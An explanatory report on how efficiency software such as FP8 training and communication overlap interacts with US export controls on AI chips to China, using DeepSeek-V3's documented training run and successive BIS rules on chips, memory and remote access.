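# Open efficiency software and AI chip export controls

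## How a training run uses chips, memory and networks

AI companies train large language models on accelerators, chips built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of the computation. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), but AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also make accelerators. The United States restricts which accelerators, memory chips and rented computing Chinese companies may obtain, on the reasoning that a company with less computing power will train weaker models. Laboratories, many of them Chinese, publish code that gets more training out of the hardware they have. Some of it uses numbers with fewer bits, some saves memory or lets chips keep calculating while they exchange data, and some lets Huawei and AMD chips run software first written for Nvidia's. If published code makes each chip do more, how much do the restrictions still limit the models Chinese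 companies can train?

Whether more efficient software can make up for a shortage of computing power depends partly on how large the gap is. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on compute at over ten times that of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Code that makes a cluster 1.3 times as productive narrows a gap that large but doesn't close it.

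The training of DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in December 2024, is documented well enough to work through in numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the model, the amount of text, the number of chips and the hours they ran. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the export rules.

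### Arithmetic, memory and links

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training feeds it text in short pieces called tokens. For each batch of tokens, the model predicts what comes next (the forward pass), works out how each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), and adjusts the parameters. This work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, with 2 in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and about 4 in the backward pass.

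High-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside the accelerator, stores the model's parameters and working data and feeds them to the arithmetic units. Training a model takes much more of this memory than running the finished one. For each parameter, DeepSeek kept a 4-byte master copy, a 4-byte gradient (the direction and size of the correction) and two 2-byte running averages. For 671 billion parameters, that comes to about 8 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, which is far more than any single accelerator holds.

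Memory speed matters as much as capacity. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, can keep the arithmetic units busy only if it uses each number several times after fetching it from memory. Multiplying two large matrices allows this reuse, but generating text mostly doesn't. To write each new token, a model reads back the stored keys and values of all the earlier tokens, known as the KV cache, and does little arithmetic on each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports a cache of about 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At 100,000 tokens of context, the cache takes up about 7 gigabytes for V3 and 52 gigabytes for Llama. The cache also matters for training, because in reinforcement learning the model writes large numbers of practice answers and learns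 from the results.

The interconnect carries data between accelerators. In DeepSeek's cluster, Nvidia's NVLink joined the eight chips inside each server and delivered about 160 gigabytes per second in practice. Data travelled between servers over InfiniBand, a type of network, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. The restriction slowed the links inside the server. According to Zhao and colleagues, the H800's NVLink runs at a nominal 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900.

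A shortage of any one of these leaves the others idle. Slow delivery of numbers from HBM idles the arithmetic units, and slow links idle both the memory and the arithmetic units. Ordinary monitoring can miss this. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that a chip short of memory bandwidth can look fully occupied while its useful output falls.

### Splitting a model over many chips

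DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts (MoE), a model in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Most of its layers have 256 experts, from which a small learned router picks eight for each token, plus one shared expert that every token uses. As a result, only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used for a given token. This requires much less arithmetic than using them all, but every parameter must still be stored because the next token may need any of the other experts.

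Engineers spread such a model over a cluster in four main ways:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own share of the text, and the groups then combine their corrections.
- Tensor parallelism cuts the matrices inside a layer into pieces, so that chips must exchange partial results within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, some of which sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.
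- Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

DeepSeek combined 16-way pipeline parallelism with 64-way expert parallelism and data parallelism. It avoided tensor parallelism in training because the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth made that method inefficient.

Expert parallelism requires all-to-all communication, in which every accelerator sends tokens to the accelerators that hold their experts and gets the results back. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates how long this would take for V3. Each token is a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers that must reach eight experts in each of 58 layers. Over the whole run, that makes about 10²⁰ bytes, or some 11 days of traffic if all of it crosses InfiniBand. Adding the return trip and the backward pass could push the total past the 55 days the run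 actually took. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, but it is not far from DeepSeek's own account, which put the ratio of computation to communication at roughly one to one before the company applied DualPipe, a schedule that does both at the same time.

The problem is not limited to restricted chips. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe it at the Allen Institute for AI, an American laboratory that trains on Nvidia's much newer B300. They ran an eight-layer test model on eight of these chips and added experts while holding the useful work per token almost constant. Their old training code, written for models without experts, slowed down as the stored parameters grew, while the rewritten code kept most of its speed. The hardware was the same throughout, but the rewrite changed several things at once, so the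 test doesn't show which of them mattered.

### How hard the chips worked

The standard measure of how efficiently a training run uses its chips is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own computation. Time spent waiting lowers MFU, and so does arithmetic that the chip repeats to save memory. The export rules rate a chip largely by its peak speed, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP), so MFU shows how far a developer falls short of that rating in practice.

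V3's pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text, covered 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, the model's 37 billion active parameters required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The phase took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, each of which can reach 989 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s) in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. At that peak rate, the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in those hours, so the MFU was about 35%.

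The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token for V3, where the rule gives 222 billion. Their count raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the MFU to 39%. This agrees with the MFU of 38.94% measured in the same paper, where the 2,048 chips processed about 273 billion tokens a day at 385 TFLOP/s each. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, which matches the reported GPU-hours. The paper also reports an MFU of 43.73% if the whole attention matrix is counted, including the half in which tokens would be compared with later ones.

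All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows that the account is consistent but doesn't independently prove it. In an outside check, Epoch AI found no sign of under-reporting and thought the cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

The peak speed used as the denominator affects MFU more than any of this. V3 did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format that is in theory twice as fast as BF16. The run's MFU is therefore half as high when measured against the FP8 peak as when measured against the BF16 peak.

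| Work counted | Peak speed assumed | MFU of the V3 run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 FLOP per active parameter | BF16, 989 TFLOP/s | 35% |
| DeepSeek's 250 billion FLOP per token | BF16, 989 TFLOP/s | 39% |
| Whole attention matrix | BF16, 989 TFLOP/s | 44% |
| 6 FLOP per active parameter | FP8, 1,978 TFLOP/s | 17% |
| DeepSeek's 250 billion FLOP per token | FP8, 1,978 TFLOP/s | 20% |
| 6 FLOP per active parameter | FP8, 1,500 TFLOP/s | 23% |

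Epoch AI calculated the figure in the last row by assuming that DeepSeek used the slower plug-in card version of the H800. DeepSeek's engineers later said their cluster used the faster SXM version, so 17% is the better figure if the work is counted the same way.

Papers differ on which peak speed to use as the denominator of MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* divides by the peak of whatever format the run uses, while Tao and colleagues use the BF16 peak even for their 8-bit runs. Neither choice quite fits V3, which kept attention and several other parts in 16 bits or more. Under the BF16 convention, MFU will rise when a developer switches to 8-bit arithmetic, even if the chips idle just as much as before.

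V3 did well by the BF16 measure. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume an MFU of 15% to 35% to estimate what Chinese developers paid for pre-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a recent pre-training run on B300s, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. A common rule of thumb is to aim above 40%, though MoE models make that hard.

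These percentages also set an upper limit on the speedup from better scheduling. A run at 39% of the BF16 peak would finish 2.6 times as fast if it wasted no cycles, and about 5 times as fast if every operation could also run at the FP8 peak. No real run gets close to either limit. Any further speedup would require fewer operations or a chip with a higher peak.

### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

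DeepSeek's report also contains the figure that made V3 famous, a training cost of $5.576 million. This is calculated from 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 each. Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million, extending the length of text the model can handle for $0.238 million, and the post-training that turned it into an assistant for $0.01 million.

The V3 report's cost figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the later reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that this reinforcement learning cost around $1 million.

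Trial runs are probably the largest missing cost. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and 22.6% at MiniMax. DeepSeek is not among the three, but if its share was in the same range, the research and development computing behind a $5.6 million final run would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

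For export controls, the total compute used for experiments and final runs may matter more than the compute used for final runs alone, because a shortage of chips limits both. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that more efficient algorithms weaken controls on compute, but that finding and testing them also takes compute.

### Effective compute, recovered performance and general gains

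How useful a cluster is to a developer depends on its physical capacity and on how well the developer uses it. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying physical compute by the efficiency with which the developer turns it into model capability, relative to a stated baseline. The idea goes back at least to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which combined growth in computing with growth in algorithmic efficiency. The paper found a 60-fold efficiency gain over three years in machine translation, but another task or baseline would give a different figure.

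Training efficiency depends on how many FLOP a model needs to reach a given quality and how many useful FLOP a chip completes per hour. Tao and colleagues separate the two when comparing MoE models with dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Needing fewer FLOP can save little time if the chip also completes fewer useful FLOP per hour. In their hypothetical example, an MoE model needs half the FLOP of a dense one but finishes training only 1.08 times as fast with poor training code, compared with 1.67 times as fast with good code.

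V3 used training FLOP more efficiently than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which Epoch AI estimates took about twice the compute to train and scored significantly worse. Judging by benchmarks, V3's effective compute was therefore more than double its physical compute, with Llama 3 70B as the baseline.

The effect of a software gain on export controls depends on who else can use it. Suppose a training run takes 80 days on unrestricted chips and 100 days on a version with slower links. Code that fully hides the delay from the slower links brings the run back to 80 days, a speed-up of 1.25 times, but cannot shorten it further. Recovered performance is a software gain of this kind, which makes up for a loss the restriction imposed and so cannot exceed that loss.

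A general efficiency gain works equally well on unrestricted hardware. If new code halves the FLOP needed to train any model, the restricted developer can train twice as much, but so can its rivals. A ten-fold compute gap then "stays a ten-fold compute gap", according to Epoch AI. Publishing the code makes this outcome more likely because laboratories with more chips can use it too.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes relative from absolute capability. An efficiency gain that both sides share changes little if the aim of a control is to keep a rival behind. It can still defeat a control meant to keep a rival from ever reaching a particular dangerous capability, because every such gain lowers the number of chips needed to get there.

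Efficiency software usually both recovers performance lost to export controls and addresses limits that unrestricted chips share. DeepSeek trained on the H800, whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia had cut to satisfy the export rules, and hid its all-to-all traffic by running it during computation. This seems to have made up for some of the lost bandwidth, but much of the traffic crossed InfiniBand, which the cut did not affect. An H100 cluster with the same network would have had to hide that traffic too.

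## What the export rules measure and restrict

DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slow links because of how the United States wrote its first rule on AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence for export to China. It can't measure the quality of a model that nobody has trained yet, so it limits properties of the hardware, such as arithmetic speed or memory speed. BIS has changed which properties count several times since October 2022, and each change left Chinese developers short of something different. Developers then need different software, because code that hides slow links does little for a chip with slow arithmetic.

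### The 2022 rule and the H800

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992. Its NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions. The newer H100 met them easily.

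The 2022 rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia complied by slowing communication between chips. The A800 and H800 are an A100 and an H100 with NVLink reduced to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800's connection to the rest of the server adds about 128, for a total of about 528, which is still under the limit. Both chips kept their memory and their full speed in the number formats used for AI.

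### Total processing performance and the H20

BIS closed this route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new rule dropped the condition on links, so the A800 and H800 now needed a licence as well. It rated chips by total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Makers count each step as two operations on their data sheets, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed they advertise in TFLOP/s. MacTOPS excludes the faster rates advertised for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros.

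For an H100, the calculation comes out almost the same in either of the two main training formats:

- In 16 bits, 989 TFLOP/s × 16 ≈ 15,800.
- In 8 bits, 1,979 TFLOP/s × 8 ≈ 15,800.

If halving the length of the numbers exactly doubles a chip's speed, its TPP is the same in both formats, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. On other chips, the format with the highest score sets the rating. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get up to twice as many operations per second from a chip without changing its rating.

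The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with advanced manufacturing processes. Without it, a buyer could have bought many small chips that were each below the TPP limit. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second category covers weaker chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

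Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below these limits. It does 148 TFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. The chip's area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it has the same 900 gigabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth and larger, faster memory.

This makes the H20 very different from the H800. A developer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, and overlapping communication with computation can't raise that peak. An H20 can be the better chip for generating text, which depends mostly on reading the KV cache from memory. It can fetch about 27 bytes from memory for every thousand 16-bit operations, compared with 3.4 for the H100. AMD similarly reduced the arithmetic capacity of its MI300X to make the MI308 for the Chinese market.

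### Restrictions on memory

Until late 2024, the rules did not control memory. BIS then added HBM to the control list as a product in its own right, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The limit is 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth for each square millimetre of the memory package, and all the HBM in production at the time exceeded it. The control took effect on 2 December 2024, with some compliance dates delayed to the end of that month, according to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

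The HBM control covers memory sold separately, not memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20. It did affect Chinese companies that build their own accelerators, especially Huawei. These companies had relied on HBM from South Korean manufacturers, and the rule also covered foreign-made memory. A shortage of HBM can limit how many accelerators Huawei completes even if it has enough processors.

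In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia told investors that the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The requirement therefore restricted the same resources that the 2023 rule had let Nvidia keep. It also stopped exports of AMD's MI308.

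### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. BIS implemented this through *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. AMD's MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 and H100 are well under both. Exporters must report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no limit on it.

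The conditions are stricter than the technical limits. An American laboratory with no stake in the deal must test, in the United States, a sample from every shipment. The exporter must show that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and must name any remote users from China, Macau and six other countries. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. Read literally, that cap would shut out chips designed only for China, since they have no American sales. In practice, it seems not to have shut out the H20. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* lists the H20 alongside the H200 as legal to sell to vetted Chinese firms in November 2026.

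Another condition applies when a Chinese buyer rents out its chips. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will pass on model weights (the trained parameters) to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. This is hard to reconcile with publishing weights for anyone to download.

BIS had approved 879,868 chips of the H200 and MI325X class for export by 11 May 2026, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries accounted for 150,000 of the approved chips and Alibaba for 75,000. The approved total is about 430 times the number of chips in DeepSeek's V3 cluster. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "there have been minimal exports of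 any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him calling the quantity "trivial" at the same hearing.

Shipments then grew for a few months. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

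### Beijing's restrictions on the same chips

The Chinese government has also kept many H200s out of Chinese data centres. Nvidia told American regulators in an August filing that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). By November, around 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

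The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. Either most of that stock wasn't part of the quarter's revenue, or one of the numbers is wrong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports the general picture. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports his view that China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped them.

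Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Its policy makes the effect of the American controls harder to estimate, because some of the shortage in 2026 was China's own choice. It also gives Chinese laboratories a reason to rewrite their code for Huawei chips even when they could legally buy Nvidia's. The chips that did get through were still useful, since 10,000 H200s are nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, and each H200 has links more than twice as fast as those chips had.

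### The chips compared

The table gives the manufacturers' peak speeds for dense matrices, and we calculated TPP from those speeds. Interconnect figures cover the fast links between accelerators and include both directions. Reliable specifications for the MI308 are scarce, and Huawei announced the figures for its Ascend 950DT before the chip's release.

| Chip | 16-bit / 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Legal status for China |
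|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 / 624 (integers) | 5,000 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 / 1,979 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 / 1,979 | 15,800 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Licence needed since 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 / 296 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since April 2025; open to vetted firms |
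| Nvidia H200 | 989 / 1,979 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Case-by-case licence since January 2026; shipments stopped by November |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 / 1,504 (integers) | 12,000 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | Chinese product; BIS warns that its use may break US rules |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – / 1,000 | 8,000 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Chinese product; the BIS warning covers advanced Chinese chips generally |
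| AMD MI300X | 1,307 / 2,615 | 20,900 | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 896 GB/s | Licence needed since launch in 2023 |
| AMD MI308 | Reduced from the MI300X | – | – | – | – | Licence needed since April 2025 |

In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" the export regulations, according to guidance quoted in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS has little power to enforce the guidance inside China, but a company with business in the United States has reason to take the warning seriously.

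TPP can also be a poor guide to how useful a chip is. The Ascend 950DT has a lower TPP than the older 910C, even though it has more memory, links about two and a half times as fast, and support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910C lacks. These features could easily matter more than peak 16-bit speed to a developer training a large mixture-of-experts model.

### Renting chips abroad

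These rules all apply to shipments of chips, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could still rent one in another country. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), an analysis by export lawyers in National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened. The October 2023 rule had barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention renting. BIS had also advised, in older guidance on cloud computing, that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

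On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that chip exports to a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever that company is located, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, explain. BIS then addressed rented access to chips in an interim final rule, a type of rule that can take effect before public comment. That rule has been in force since 19 November 2026.

The new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The limit equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips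 Abroad* (2026) puts the H100 figure at 750. DeepSeek's V3 cluster, at 32 million TPP, would be nearly three times the limit. Because TPP is a rate, the rule limits how fast a customer can compute but not for how long.

The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" so that companies can't avoid the limit by spreading a large cluster over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a provider rents a Chinese company 3,000 H100s, with 600 at each of five sites. Each site is under the limit, but if the sites work as one system, the total is 47 million TPP and the supplier needs a licence.

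Law firms describe the threshold slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to capacity provided to a company, whereas Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A data centre with ten unrelated Chinese customers at 2 million TPP each would be within the limit if BIS counts each customer separately, but well over it if BIS adds them together.

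The rule also covers chips already in place. A foreign data centre needs authorisation from BIS if it starts selling more than the permitted amount of access after installing its chips, as National Law Review (2026) explains in a separate summary. Centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Suppliers can't avoid the rule by not asking questions. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that if a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary. BIS will review applications case by case, but it hasn't explained how it will decide them or what happens to a centre that is still waiting when the 90 days run out.

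The data-centre rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts or products to show a user, if the parties file information with BIS. The rule also does not cover HBM sold separately, though the 2024 control still applies to it.

The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted to unauthorised users. American companies operating there are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports, but these companies are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers. The rule also narrows the ways a manufacturer can show that a design is not a restricted data-centre chip, which makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced processors made by foreign manufacturers.

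Finally, the November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, the Biden administration's attempt at a worldwide system. The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, capped how many chips some of them could import and controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so removing the tiers changed little in practice, but the rescission also removed the control on model weights from the regulations.

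BIS maintains that renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023 and that the new rule only makes this explicit. Many companies had understood the law differently. WilmerHale also questions whether existing law lets BIS regulate such a service, since the agency had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. A successful legal challenge could weaken the rule. Nvidia nevertheless announced on 30 November that it would apply the data-centre rule worldwide and require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use software that verifies where their chips are, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia also supports writing the rule into law, which would settle the question of authority.

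## Training with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek trained V3 largely in FP8, which doubles an H800's peak speed without raising its TPP. Nvidia's software already supported FP8 training, but according to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used it before V3. Preserving the model's quality was the hard part, because training produces very large and very small numbers, and 8 bits can represent only a limited range.

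### What fewer bits save

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. BF16 gives 8 bits to the exponent and 7 to the mantissa. FP8 comes in two versions. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, and E5M2 has 5 and 2. To multiply two numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. The circuit that multiplies mantissas shrinks roughly with the square of their length, so a designer can fit many more 8-bit multipliers than 16-bit ones into the same area of silicon. Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H200 and H20, runs 8-bit operations at twice the 16-bit rate.

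An 8-bit value also takes up one byte instead of two, so HBM and the links between chips can deliver twice as many values per second. An operation limited by memory bandwidth can therefore speed up as much as one limited by arithmetic.

### Why a simple switch to FP8 fails

The largest number E4M3 can represent is 448, and the smallest above zero is about 0.002. BF16 can represent numbers above 10³⁸. E4M3 also has only eight values between one power of two and the next, so rounding can change a number by up to 6%. Rounding errors partly cancel out when thousands of products are added together. Numbers outside the range are a bigger problem, because anything well above 448 overflows and anything below about 0.001 becomes zero.

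The usual remedy is to rescale the numbers before converting them. The software divides a group of values by a scale s, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *FP8-Flow-MoE*, define for E4M3 as:

s = largest absolute value in the group / 448

After the multiplication, the software multiplies the result by s to restore its size. If a whole matrix shares one scale, a single very large value, known as an outlier, sets s for millions of ordinary values and pushes them towards zero.

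Language models regularly produce such outliers. *PowLU* (2026) traces many of them to SwiGLU, a non-linear function that most current models apply between two matrix multiplications. For a large input x, SwiGLU's output approaches x², so an input of 30 becomes about 900, twice the E4M3 maximum. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that other functions in the same family also amplify outliers, and that the common practice of normalising before each block of the model does too.

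A group of 256 activations (the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer) shows the effect of an outlier. Nearly all of them are below 0.1, but one is 4,480. A single scale for all 256 is 4,480 / 448 = 10. If each run of 128 values has its own scale, the half without the outlier is converted much more accurately, because its largest value is 0.0896 and its scale is therefore 0.0002. The table shows four values from that half after conversion to E4M3 and back.

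| Original value | One scale for all 256 (s = 10) | Own scale for these 128 (s = 0.0002) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0896 | 0.0977 (9% too high) | 0.0896 (exact) |
| 0.05 | 0.0586 (17% too high) | 0.0512 (2% too high) |
| 0.03 | 0.0391 (30% too high) | 0.0288 (4% too low) |
| 0.009 | 0 (lost) | 0.0088 (2% too low) |

The outlier's 127 neighbours still have a scale of 10 and suffer the same errors as before, but the damage stops there.

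Long sums cause a separate problem. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. Hopper's tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, add up FP8 products with less precision than FP32, the 32-bit format engineers normally use for such sums. Zhao and colleagues explain that the chip lines up 32 products by their largest exponent, keeps 13 fraction bits and cuts off the rest. With 13 bits, a running total of 8,192 can change only in steps of 1, so adding 0.9 has no effect. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%.

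### DeepSeek's recipe

Training uses each weight matrix in three multiplications. One computes the layer's output in the forward pass. In the backward pass, another sends the error back to earlier layers, and a third works out how to correct the weights. DeepSeek ran all three in FP8. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the parts that stayed in BF16 or FP32:

- the embedding, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and the output head, which turns the model's final values into predictions
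- the routers that choose experts
- normalisation
- attention

These parts are either sensitive to rounding or use so little compute that FP8 would not save much. DeepSeek also kept the master weights, gradients and optimiser averages in higher precision.

DeepSeek gave each activation tile its own scale. A tile is 1×128, meaning 128 consecutive values belonging to one token. Weights have one scale for each 128×128 block. A single multiplication then works as follows:

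1. The software finds the largest value in each tile and block, computes the scales and rounds everything to E4M3.
2. The tensor cores multiply 128 pairs of 8-bit numbers and add up the products at their limited precision.
3. The chip copies this partial sum to its general-purpose units, the CUDA cores, which multiply it by the activation scale and the weight scale.
4. The CUDA cores add the result to a running total in FP32.
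5. After the last group of 128, the chip writes out the total in BF16 or FP32.

All 128 products in a partial sum share the same two scales, so the CUDA cores can apply both scales once per sum:

output = Σ over groups (activation scale × weight scale × sum of 128 products)

The same transfer to the CUDA cores therefore solves both the outlier problem and the long-sum problem. DeepSeek found that 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved precision without slowing the chip much. To hide the delay, one group of threads transfers its partial sums while another keeps the tensor cores busy. DeepSeek's V3 report calls the overhead minimal, but in a later DeepSeek paper, Zhao and colleagues listed the constant movement of partial sums as a large overhead and asked chip makers to build scaling into the tensor cores.

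DeepSeek also tried the simpler option of 128×128 blocks for the backward multiplication that passes errors to earlier layers. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way on about 300 billion tokens diverged, meaning its error grew instead of shrinking. DeepSeek suspects that error signals differ greatly between tokens, so when a block covers 128 tokens, one token's outliers make the other tokens' values less precise.

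Small tiles also allowed DeepSeek to use E4M3 everywhere. Earlier systems used E5M2 for the backward pass because it has a wider range, although it rounds more coarsely. DeepSeek's scales made up for E4M3's narrower range. DeepSeek computed these scales from the current values, whereas some earlier systems estimated them from previous training steps.

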